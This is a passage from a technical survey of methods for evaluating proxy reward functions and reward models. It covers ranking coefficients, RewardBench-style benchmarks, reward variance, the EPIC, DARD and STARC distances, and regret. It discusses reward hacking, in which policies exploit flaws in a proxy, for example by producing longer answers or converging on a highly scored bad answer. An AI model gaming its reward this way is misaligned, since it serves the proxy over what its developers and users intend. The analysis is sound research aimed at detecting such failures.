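A good measure should also ignore changes to a reward function that don't affect what an agent ought to do. Developers often add shaping rewards, bonuses for progress that help an agent learn. Potential-based shaping gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run that never ends, the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once in the discounted sum, so these terms cancel and the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state.

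Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged if and only if the two members of every compared pair start from the same distribution over states. With a shared starting distribution, shaping shifts both returns by the same amount. If the starting distributions differ, some choice of potentials will reverse the pair's order. For example, returns of 10 and 8 become 5 and 8 if the first run starts in a state with potential 5 and the second in a state with potential 0. In the one-step case, the starting state is the prompt, so the condition means comparing only answers to the same prompt. For runs that never end, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the coefficient unchanged.

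If all the trajectories come from one region of the environment, the coefficient can miss faults elsewhere, so the paper recommends sampling trajectories that look different from each other. In its test environment, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with coefficients from 1,200.

That environment is a small grid in which an agent has to eat but cannot eat while thirsty. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and then chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The paper reports this rise of 28 percentage points as a 41% increase in success, which is a relative figure. Nine of the eleven said that a version with the coefficient gave them the most useful information.

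The researchers in this study produced the ranking from the time each agent spent without hunger, not from a person's judgment. They used the same measure to judge the trained policies. So the study shows that people choose better reward functions when they know how well each one fits a correct ranking. It does not test what happens when the expert's ranking is noisy or mistaken.

The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a real person's judgements and a harder task. Eleven other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a spacecraft in a simulator. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips to provide the standard. All participants could see the returns their weights gave each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final reward functions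 landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant but fragile, because the control group's standard error was also 20 points, as it would be if one person's agents always landed on the pad and the other four people's never did.

Participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers went on to train reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. Tau counts each pair as simply right or wrong, which gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth function of the difference in returns:

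average over pairs of y × tanh(α × (return of first − return of second)),

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. As α grows, this approaches the original coefficient. Because tanh flattens out, a pair that the model gets badly wrong has almost no influence on training. The standard loss, based on the Bradley–Terry model, keeps pulling hard on such pairs, some of which are labelling mistakes.

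In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers labelled the faster of two laps as preferred, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 with the standard loss and 276.0 with the default reward. The gains elsewhere were smaller and uncertain. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained on Soft-TAC rewards scored 1,011 and those trained with the standard loss scored 991. Policies trained on the true reward scored 2,540, so rewards that fit people's comparisons well still led to less than half the attainable score.

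Others use the coefficient to save training time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many candidate reward functions for a racing agent, and train only those that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds. Each discarded candidate saves a full training run, which takes about ten days. A model produces the preferences by comparing the agents' recorded drives, so the filter can't be used in the first round, when there are no preferences yet.

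When researchers know the true reward, they can use the coefficient to grade reward-learning methods. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for five methods on three simulated robots. The best coefficients for the three robots were 0.72, 0.88 and 0.63. If there were no ties, these would mean that 86%, 94% and 82% of pairs were in the right order. No method was best on all three robots.

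### Reward-model benchmarks and best-of-n

Developers of language models usually compare reward models on a public benchmark, a set of prompts with answers already labelled as better or worse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the most thoroughly tested, has 1,865 prompts. In most of them, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. A single overrated answer can lower accuracy sharply in this format. The proxy in the coding example orders 60% of pairs correctly, but of the five possible sets of four answers, it picks the best answer only in the set without E, which gives it a below-chance accuracy of 20%.

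Part of the benchmark tests more than rank order. Some questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. On these, a reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and also for keeping the score gap between correct and incorrect answers wider than the spread among the correct ones.

To test the benchmark's predictive value, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test result of the answers it selected.

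A rank measure ought to do well here. Best-of-n never changes the policy, and only the order of the sampled answers affects which one it returns. Figures from *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, by Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), show how closely the two go together. They measured Spearman's rho between five proxies and a sixth reward model that served as the standard, on three datasets. They also reported how best-of-n compared with picking an answer at random. These are seven of the 15 combinations:

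| Spearman's rho between proxy and standard | How often best-of-n beat a random answer |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 47.3% |
| 0.14 | 53.7% |
| 0.29 | 69.7% |
| 0.39 | 79.5% |
| 0.50 | 84.9% |
| 0.62 | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.2% |

Selecting by the proxy was worthwhile even at a moderate rank correlation (rho), but at 0.09 it was no better than picking at random. Rho measures agreement across the whole ranking, while best-of-n uses only the top, so a proxy with a small positive rho can still rank poor candidates first.

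The correlation of 0.87 from RewardBench 2 probably overstates how well the benchmark helps developers choose a reward model. The 113 reward models had a wide range of scores, and any reasonable test can separate very weak models from strong ones. A developer usually has to choose among a few good candidates, where the scores are closer together and the correlation is likely to be lower.

### Benchmarks and reinforcement learning

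Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the policy changes in response to the reward model and may produce outputs that the benchmark doesn't contain. Malik and colleagues trained an open language model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes small updates to raise the probability of outputs with above-average scores. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. A version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

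Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, so the benchmark was of some use. But those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same level as direct training. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which leaves out any decline later in training and may hide some differences between reward models.

The origin of the reward model mattered more. High-scoring reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, often failed to improve the Tulu 3 policy at all, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n performance well but reinforcement learning performance poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to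 apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that scores on the original RewardBench generally tracked the quality of reward models, but a higher score did not always mean that the trained policy did better on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. Susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept answer length much more stable.

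Two reward models can have almost the same accuracy and lead to opposite outcomes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between answers. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then used each model to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other collapsed.

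Lai and colleagues suspected that the second reward model was often right for the wrong reasons. In their example, the better reply to a user who froze during a presentation is better because it is kind, but a reward model may score it higher because it has bullet points. This counts as correct on a benchmark, but during training the policy can learn to produce bullet points without the kindness.

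To measure this, they had a strong language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write a reference explanation for each labelled pair and check whether the reward model's explanation named the same deciding factors. Depending on the benchmark, the explanations didn't match for 37% to 62% of the correct choices made by the reward model behind the collapse, and for 20% to 40% of those made by the other. This comparison can't show that the mismatches caused the collapse, because the two models differ in many other ways. Lai and colleagues got better evidence by training reward models to match the reference explanations as well as the labels, which reduced the mismatches and improved the resulting policies. However, a reward model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice. Gemini 3 Pro also scored highest on this test, for which it wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

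Personalized RewardBench tests reward models against users' individual rubrics. Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by their accuracy on this benchmark and by the quality of the answers they led to. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. They call benchmark accuracy a faithful predictor of a reward model's effect on a policy, and the correlations were at least higher than those for two earlier personalised benchmarks, which lay between 0.03 and 0.14. Small samples of reward models are a problem throughout this literature.

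But the comparison included only six reward models. If we put six items in random order, rho reaches 0.37 about one time in four and 0.26 about one time in three. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are robust because they estimated each accuracy from roughly a thousand examples. That reduces the uncertainty in each model's accuracy, but the main uncertainty comes from having only six models.

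### Reward variance

One reason for the weak link is that reinforcement learning depends on the distances between scores as well as on their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study a quantity they call reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the outputs that a policy gives to a prompt:

Var(r) = ½ × the average of (r(y) − r(y′))² over two independent outputs y and y′.

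If likely outputs all get nearly the same score, the variance is low and training gets little signal, however well the reward model orders them. In the coding example, the variance of the faulty proxy under the reference policy is 4.37. A second proxy that gives A, B, C, D and E the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −10 would order all ten pairs correctly, and its scores would cover a slightly wider range. But nearly all of that range separates E from the rest, and E almost never occurs, so the variance is only 0.11. Training on this proxy would move towards D much more slowly.

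Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount, measured by either the proxy or the intended score. The bound is proportional to the variance of the proxy's scores across the model's initial outputs, raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly but gives a very high score to one good output.

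Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and a strong reward model as the standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from an existing dataset, and built a sixth by compressing the standard's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed one and the standard itself, with all scores on a common scale.

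| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Standard with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Standard itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

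The compressed standard improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the standard itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

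The negative correlations may not hold for other reward models. They come from six models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship varies with the models chosen. Variance also predicts how fast training progresses, but not its final result. In longer runs, gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. In another experiment, which used public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own score the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

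Variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate the typical outputs of one language model but give nearly equal scores to those of another. In the same experiment with public reward models, the best reward model differed between starting policies. This may partly explain why reward models of a different lineage did so badly in the RewardBench 2 experiments. It also means no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can rank reward models correctly for everyone.

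### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* asks instead what each error does to training, and the answer depends on how likely the output was at the start. The analysis uses a simplified policy trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. If each output has its own adjustable parameter, the push that training gives an output at any moment is

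probability of the output × (its proxy score − the policy's average proxy score).

Under the reference policy in the coding example, the average proxy score is 2.50. The push is 0.149 × 3.50 = 0.52 for D and 0.25 × 1.50 = 0.37 for C. For E it is 0.001 × 5.50 = 0.0055, about a hundredth of the push on D. Early training on the faulty proxy would therefore improve the assistant and barely change the probability of E. But E has the highest proxy score, and the push on it grows with its probability, so a long enough run would end with the assistant producing E. An error on an improbable output is benign only for a limited amount of training, and the paper's guarantee requires the output's starting probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training runs.

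Errors in the proxy score are usually harmless when the output scores below the policy's starting average. Training makes such outputs less likely, so it makes little difference whether a poor answer gets 0 or 1. The errors do matter if the output was actually the best one, because training then makes the policy less likely to produce it, or if the output is so similar to high-scoring ones that training makes them all more likely.

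Some errors in a proxy reward speed up training. If the best output is rare at the start and a mediocre one is common, even a perfect reward reinforces the mediocre output more, because of its higher probability. The policy concentrates on it, the average score rises to nearly the mediocre level, and progress almost stops. This happened in a simulation where the best output earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough to begin with. By the same mechanism, a proxy that gives a middling score to a bad but common output can delay training, even if it ranks that output below the best one.

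The effect also appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt carried two formatting constraints, and the goal was to satisfy both. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. When the two constraints started out about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

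These results suggest a better way to count errors. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of examples in which

highest proxy score among the rejected answers < the larger of (proxy score of the preferred answer, average proxy score of the policy's own outputs).

Harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong order as an error when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since training will move the policy away from them anyway. If the proxy in the coding example also swapped the scores of A and B, its accuracy over the ten pairs would fall from 60% to 50%. Its harm-aware accuracy would stay at 60%, because the rejected answer, A, would score only 2. The four errors that involve E would still count, because E scores 8. Harm-aware accuracy takes little more computation than ordinary accuracy, but it needs samples from the policy, so its value depends on the starting policy.

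The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains in true reward with the reward models' accuracies, measured beforehand. A separate reward model again served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gains than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs of probable answers did not consistently help.

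Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The main experiment measured accuracy on the same prompts that the researchers used for training, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak correlation. A developer choosing between two decent reward models for reinforcement learning still learns more by doing a short training run with each and judging the results independently of both reward models than by comparing their ranking accuracies.

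## Distances between reward functions

Rank measures can't show how bad answer E is in the coding example, because they ignore the distances between scores. Comparing the scores themselves avoids this, but two reward functions can differ in many ways that don't affect behaviour, and a useful comparison has to ignore those differences. Since 2020, researchers have built several distance measures that rewrite both reward functions in a standard form and then compare the results.

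Instead of comparing reward functions directly, one can train a policy on the proxy and observe its behavior. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, argue that this takes a lot of compute and that a bad result may be due to the training algorithm rather than the proxy. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A is blocked it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

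### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the order of policies unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping. When actions have uncertain results, rewards can also be redistributed over next states without changing the order, as long as the average stays the same. For example, if an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 5 either way, because a policy's value depends only on averages. This equivalence holds only at those odds. If the action starts to succeed two times in three, the first reward averages 6.67 and the second still averages 5.

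In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and redistribution of reward across successor states that preserves its expected value. Subtracting one reward function from the other gives a difference that depends on their units and can hide a complete reversal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that multiplying a reward function and its negative by a tiny positive number makes them almost equal, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

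### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their measure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. Its inputs are two reward functions and a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition counts. A transition is a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The first step, canonicalisation, removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

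where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The term R(s, A, S′) gives the average reward for leaving state s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 5, this average falls by 5 too, and subtracting it undoes the change. The term that starts from s′ does the same for the state where the step ends, and the last term cancels what is left over, including any constant.

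The second step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution. This is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how closely one follows the other along a straight line. Units don't affect it. The third step turns the correlation into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

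The coding example has one prompt and one action, so canonicalisation only subtracts a constant from each score. Correlation ignores constants, so we can use the original scores. Weighted by the reference policy, their covariance is 4.27 and their variances are 4.49 and 4.37, which gives a correlation of 4.27/√(4.49 × 4.37), or 0.96. The table repeats the calculation with the five answers weighted equally, and with an even mixture of the two weightings.

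| Coverage distribution | Correlation | Distance | Smallest possible K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.96 | 0.13 | 1,000 |
| Even mixture | −0.16 | 0.76 | 10 |
| Uniform | −0.41 | 0.84 | 5 |

Unlike a rank measure, this distance depends on how bad answer E is. If E's intended score were −0.1 instead of −10, the distance under uniform coverage would fall from 0.84 to 0.62.

The last column of the table comes from a theorem. Gleave and colleagues prove that someone who optimises the proxy perfectly, instead of the intended objective, loses at most

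16 × K × ‖r*‖ × D / (1 − γ)

in intended value, where ‖r*‖ is the overall size of the intended rewards. K corrects for poor coverage. It must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. The best policy for the faulty proxy always gives answer E, which has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, so K is at least 1,000.

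If ‖r*‖ is the root mean square of the intended scores and γ is 0, the bound under reference-policy coverage is about 7,000 points. The largest possible loss in this example is 16 points, the difference between D and E, so the bound is uninformative. The distance would have to be about 0.0003 for the bound to fall to 16. Uniform coverage reduces K to 5, but the distance is larger, so the bound is still more than 370 points. The theorem guarantees that the loss approaches 0 as the distance does, but it doesn't help much in interpreting a distance such as 0.13.

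EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to a third. If a carefully built reference reward is within 0.1 of the intended objective, a proxy at distance 0.2 from the reference is at most 0.3 from the intended objective. Gleave and colleagues suggest using such a reference in benchmarks whose true reward is expensive to query. But someone still has to establish the 0.1 bound, and doing so without access to the intended scores is the original measurement problem. Gleave and colleagues also suggest clustering reward models built by different methods, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be right, but this works only if the methods don't share a bias.

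### Coverage and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions in four ways and trained new policies on each. One method fitted rewards to labels, another fitted them to preferences, and two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The researchers also designed a reward called Mirage to produce a misleading EPIC result. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

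The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true one under three kinds of coverage, and the true return of policies trained on that reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Random actions | Expert's actions | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
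| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance separated the good rewards from the bad among the four learned ones under every kind of coverage. It also did so for a second maze with the wall in a different place, even though the researchers had calculated the distances in the first maze. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its reward functions did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Those reward functions seem to have been adequate for the transitions these policies made, but a policy trained on them from scratch did poorly.

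Mirage scored better than every learned reward when the coverage came from random or expert actions, yet policies trained on it did almost as badly as the worst. Random exploration rarely reaches the distant spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture of the two reached it because the expert's actions carry the agent around the wall and the random ones then take it off the expert's path. Answer E is a similar case because it is too rare under the reference policy to have much effect on the distance.

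Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of the transitions that could plausibly occur. They add that testing a reward model as a black box gives information only about the cases tested. The mixture worked in a small maze with one known trap, but an auditor who doesn't know where a proxy fails can't be sure that any mixture covers those cases.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

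Coverage can also be too broad. EPIC's canonicalisation pairs states at random, so it also evaluates the reward for impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. But a learned reward function has not been trained on such transitions, and its outputs for them are close to arbitrary.

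In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) found that a reward model can be far from the true reward by EPIC distance and still produce good policies. They trained the model to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward for an agent that has to avoid bouncing balls. Using a coverage distribution generated by random actions, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about what an unrelated reward would get. But policies trained on the model earned 12.0, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward.

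The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is an alternative to EPIC that uses a model of the environment to choose which transitions enter the averages. It draws next states that the agent could reach from s and from s′, instead of drawing them at random. The rest of the calculation is the same. DARD gave a distance of 0.03 for the same reward model.

In a second simulation, Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. EPIC put a reward model fitted to preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to reward values (0.165 against 0.182), although policies trained on the preference model earned a return of 33 and those trained on the other earned 82. DARD ranked the two models correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the other, but the small difference doesn't show how much worse the preference model would do. In the bouncing-balls task,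 a model with a larger DARD distance of 0.110 led to a return of 10.8, which was still higher than the return from training on the true reward. The distances are therefore hard to compare between environments.

DARD depends on the environment staying similar to the one in training. It also works badly when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, because noise in the reward model is then larger than the differences between them. This happens with a robot that moves in very small time steps. Wulfe and colleagues offer no bound on the loss.

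### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of distances, the Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. Each is computed in three steps:

1. Canonicalise both reward functions, removing redistribution over next states as well as shaping.
2. Divide each result by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

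There are several ways to do each step. For the first, the paper's main experiments use value-adjusted levelling (VAL). VAL fixes any policy, such as acting at random, and replaces the reward for each action with how much better it is to take that action once and then return to the policy than to follow the policy throughout. In the one-step case, this is the answer's score minus the average score.

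STARC distances come with guarantees about policy changes that do not lower the proxy score. A distance is sound if it limits how much intended value any such change can lose, as a share of the range between the best and worst attainable values. It is complete if a large distance means that some such change loses a large share. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

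Two versions of the coding example illustrate the guarantees. In the first, the STARC distance for the faulty proxy is 0.84 with the canonicalisation that Skalse and Abate use, the same as EPIC's under uniform coverage. The worst change that does not lower the proxy score, from always giving D to always giving E, loses the whole range of 16 points. The second version removes answer E and raises D's proxy score from 6 to 7, and the distance is 0.05. The worst such change is then from always giving C to a mixture of D and A with the same proxy score, which loses 0.57 points out of a range of 6, or about 10%. Both proxies are hackable, but the distance is much smaller for the one with the smaller worst-case loss.

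The theorems establish only that suitable constants exist for a given environment, and those constants may be large. A distance of 0.05 does not by itself imply any particular percentage loss.

EPIC is not sound in this sense, because its bound scales with the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same. It is also not complete, since Skalse and colleagues show that two reward functions can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank policies identically in every environment. They also show that DARD can be positive when two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. One advantage of EPIC is that it does not depend on the environment's dynamics, whereas a STARC distance applies to one environment and needs recalculating if the dynamics change.

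Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret from optimising one reward in a pair instead of the other. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. Summing absolute differences instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Some details of the calculation mattered far more than the choice between methods. EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052 when combined with different ways of measuring size and distance. Random rewards in tiny environments also differ greatly from the proxies that developers use, which usually resemble the intended objective and fail in particular situations.

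Larger environments also require estimation, and the estimates there were less accurate. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself and estimated a distance of about 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the true distance is 0. They attribute the error to noise, which their estimator counts as real difference, and note that it still ranked the rewards they tested in the right order. Their other results suggest that noise weakens the correlation and moves the estimates towards 1.41, the value expected for unrelated rewards. A random reward came out at 1.38, and the exact opposite of the true reward came out at 1.71 instead of 2. A correct ranking is useful to someone choosing between several proxies, but an auditor who had only the shaped reward would have seen 0.9 and wrongly suspected a serious fault.

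### Sparse data and newer tests

EPIC and DARD need rewards for many combinations of states, but real datasets contain few of them. A grid of 100 squares has 10,000 possible pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400 different transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured how missing transitions affect EPIC's estimates for a reward whose canonical value should be the same however it is shaped. EPIC's estimates of that value did not vary when all transitions were sampled. Their standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

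Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages so that errors from missing transitions largely cancel. They used it to identify which of several agents a reward function came from by finding the most similar reward functions of known origin. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. When the rewards were StarCraft II's default game scores, accuracy was 67.4% with EPIC and 76.5% with SRRD. The experiment did not test whether SRRD can predict how much harm a proxy will do.

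*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses EPIC to check reward models that work from images. These are vision-language models that score a camera image by how well it matches a written goal. The researchers fine-tuned them so that their scores reflect simple facts about each task, for example that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning right. The EPIC distance from the true reward fell in all four tasks, from 0.43 to 0.28 in the best case and from 0.34 to 0.31 in the worst, and policies trained on the new scores learned faster. The paper also reports lower distances and better performance for starting models of varying quality, which fits the idea that a smaller distance helps. But each comparison is between a model and its own fine-tuned version, so the results are weaker evidence about choosing between unrelated reward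 models.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise its EPIC distance from a target. A low distance on the same coverage distribution is then no longer independent evidence that the reward is good, because the distance has become a proxy that training optimises.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) studies four systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code and revises it after seeing how policies trained on it behave. The paper measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the benchmark's own. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distances were between about 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. From the first round to the last, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of system and task, and rose significantly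 in ten.

The distance was also almost unrelated to how well the policies performed. Its Spearman correlation with a reward's rank by benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four simulated movement tasks, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

There are three possible explanations. The researchers compared only the best reward from each round, which left out very bad rewards like those in PointMaze that are easy to tell from good ones. The coverage came from a competent policy, the kind that failed to expose Mirage. And EPIC concerns what a reward favours under perfect optimisation, while benchmark scores also depend on how easily a policy learns from the reward in limited time. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but the distance would have been almost no help to a developer choosing among decent candidates.

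### Language-model reward models

Much of this is unnecessary when a reward model scores whole answers to single prompts, because there are no uncertain next states and no impossible transitions to avoid. Shaping can only add a constant to all the scores for a given prompt, so canonicalisation means subtracting each prompt's average score.

Subtracting each prompt's mean score matters because reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which don't fix the constant added to each prompt's scores. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 2 on each of two prompts, and another scores them 11 and 12 on the first prompt and 1 and 2 on the second. On each prompt, both models score the second answer one point higher than the first, but the correlation between their raw scores is 0.10. Subtracting each prompt's mean raises the correlation to 1.

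Ignoring scale is less safe because training a language model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and multiplying the rewards by ten makes that penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards. Two reward models at distance 0 can therefore produce different policies unless the developer adjusts the penalty to match.

Coverage is the hardest part. We can't weight all possible answers equally, as we did with five, and almost all of them would be gibberish. Sampling from the reference policy gives realistic answers but makes K very large. If the reference policy gives each word of a 200-word answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so K must be at least 10⁶⁰ to cover a trained policy that always gives that answer. K is smaller when optimisation is limited. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer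 by at most n, so a distance measured on the reference policy's answers is more informative about best-of-16 than about a long training run.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the approach can carry over to training on human feedback. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider distances particularly suitable when a dataset with true rewards is available. However, direct tests on the reward models behind chat assistants are hard to find, and Nyanhongo and colleagues leave language models to future work. A useful test would measure distances for several reward models, train a policy on each, and compare the distances with the training results, as researchers have already done for ranking accuracy. The answers used to measure distance would have to include some that the reference policy seldom gives, such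 as samples from policies already trained hard on other proxies. Someone would also have to score those answers by the intended objective, on a scale where distances are meaningful.

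## Estimating regret

A distance between two reward functions measures how far their scores differ, but developers usually want to know how much intended value is lost as a result. Regret measures that loss for a given policy, so estimating it means choosing a policy to judge and another to compare it with, then finding out how stakeholders would score the outputs of both.

### Regret and its baselines

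The regret of a policy π is

Regret(π) = J*(π*) − J*(π),

where J* is value by the intended score and π* is the best attainable policy. Normalised regret divides this by the difference in intended value between the best and worst attainable policies, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the coding example, choosing by proxy score always gives answer E. The regret is 6 − (−10) = 16, the range is also 16, and normalised regret is 1, the worst possible result.

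| Policy | Intended value | Regret | Normalised regret | Loss against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | 6 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Reference policy | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Always E | −10 | 16 | 1 | 12.5 |

The last column shows whether optimisation has made the assistant better or worse than it was before. A policy can improve and still fall far short of the best possible policy.

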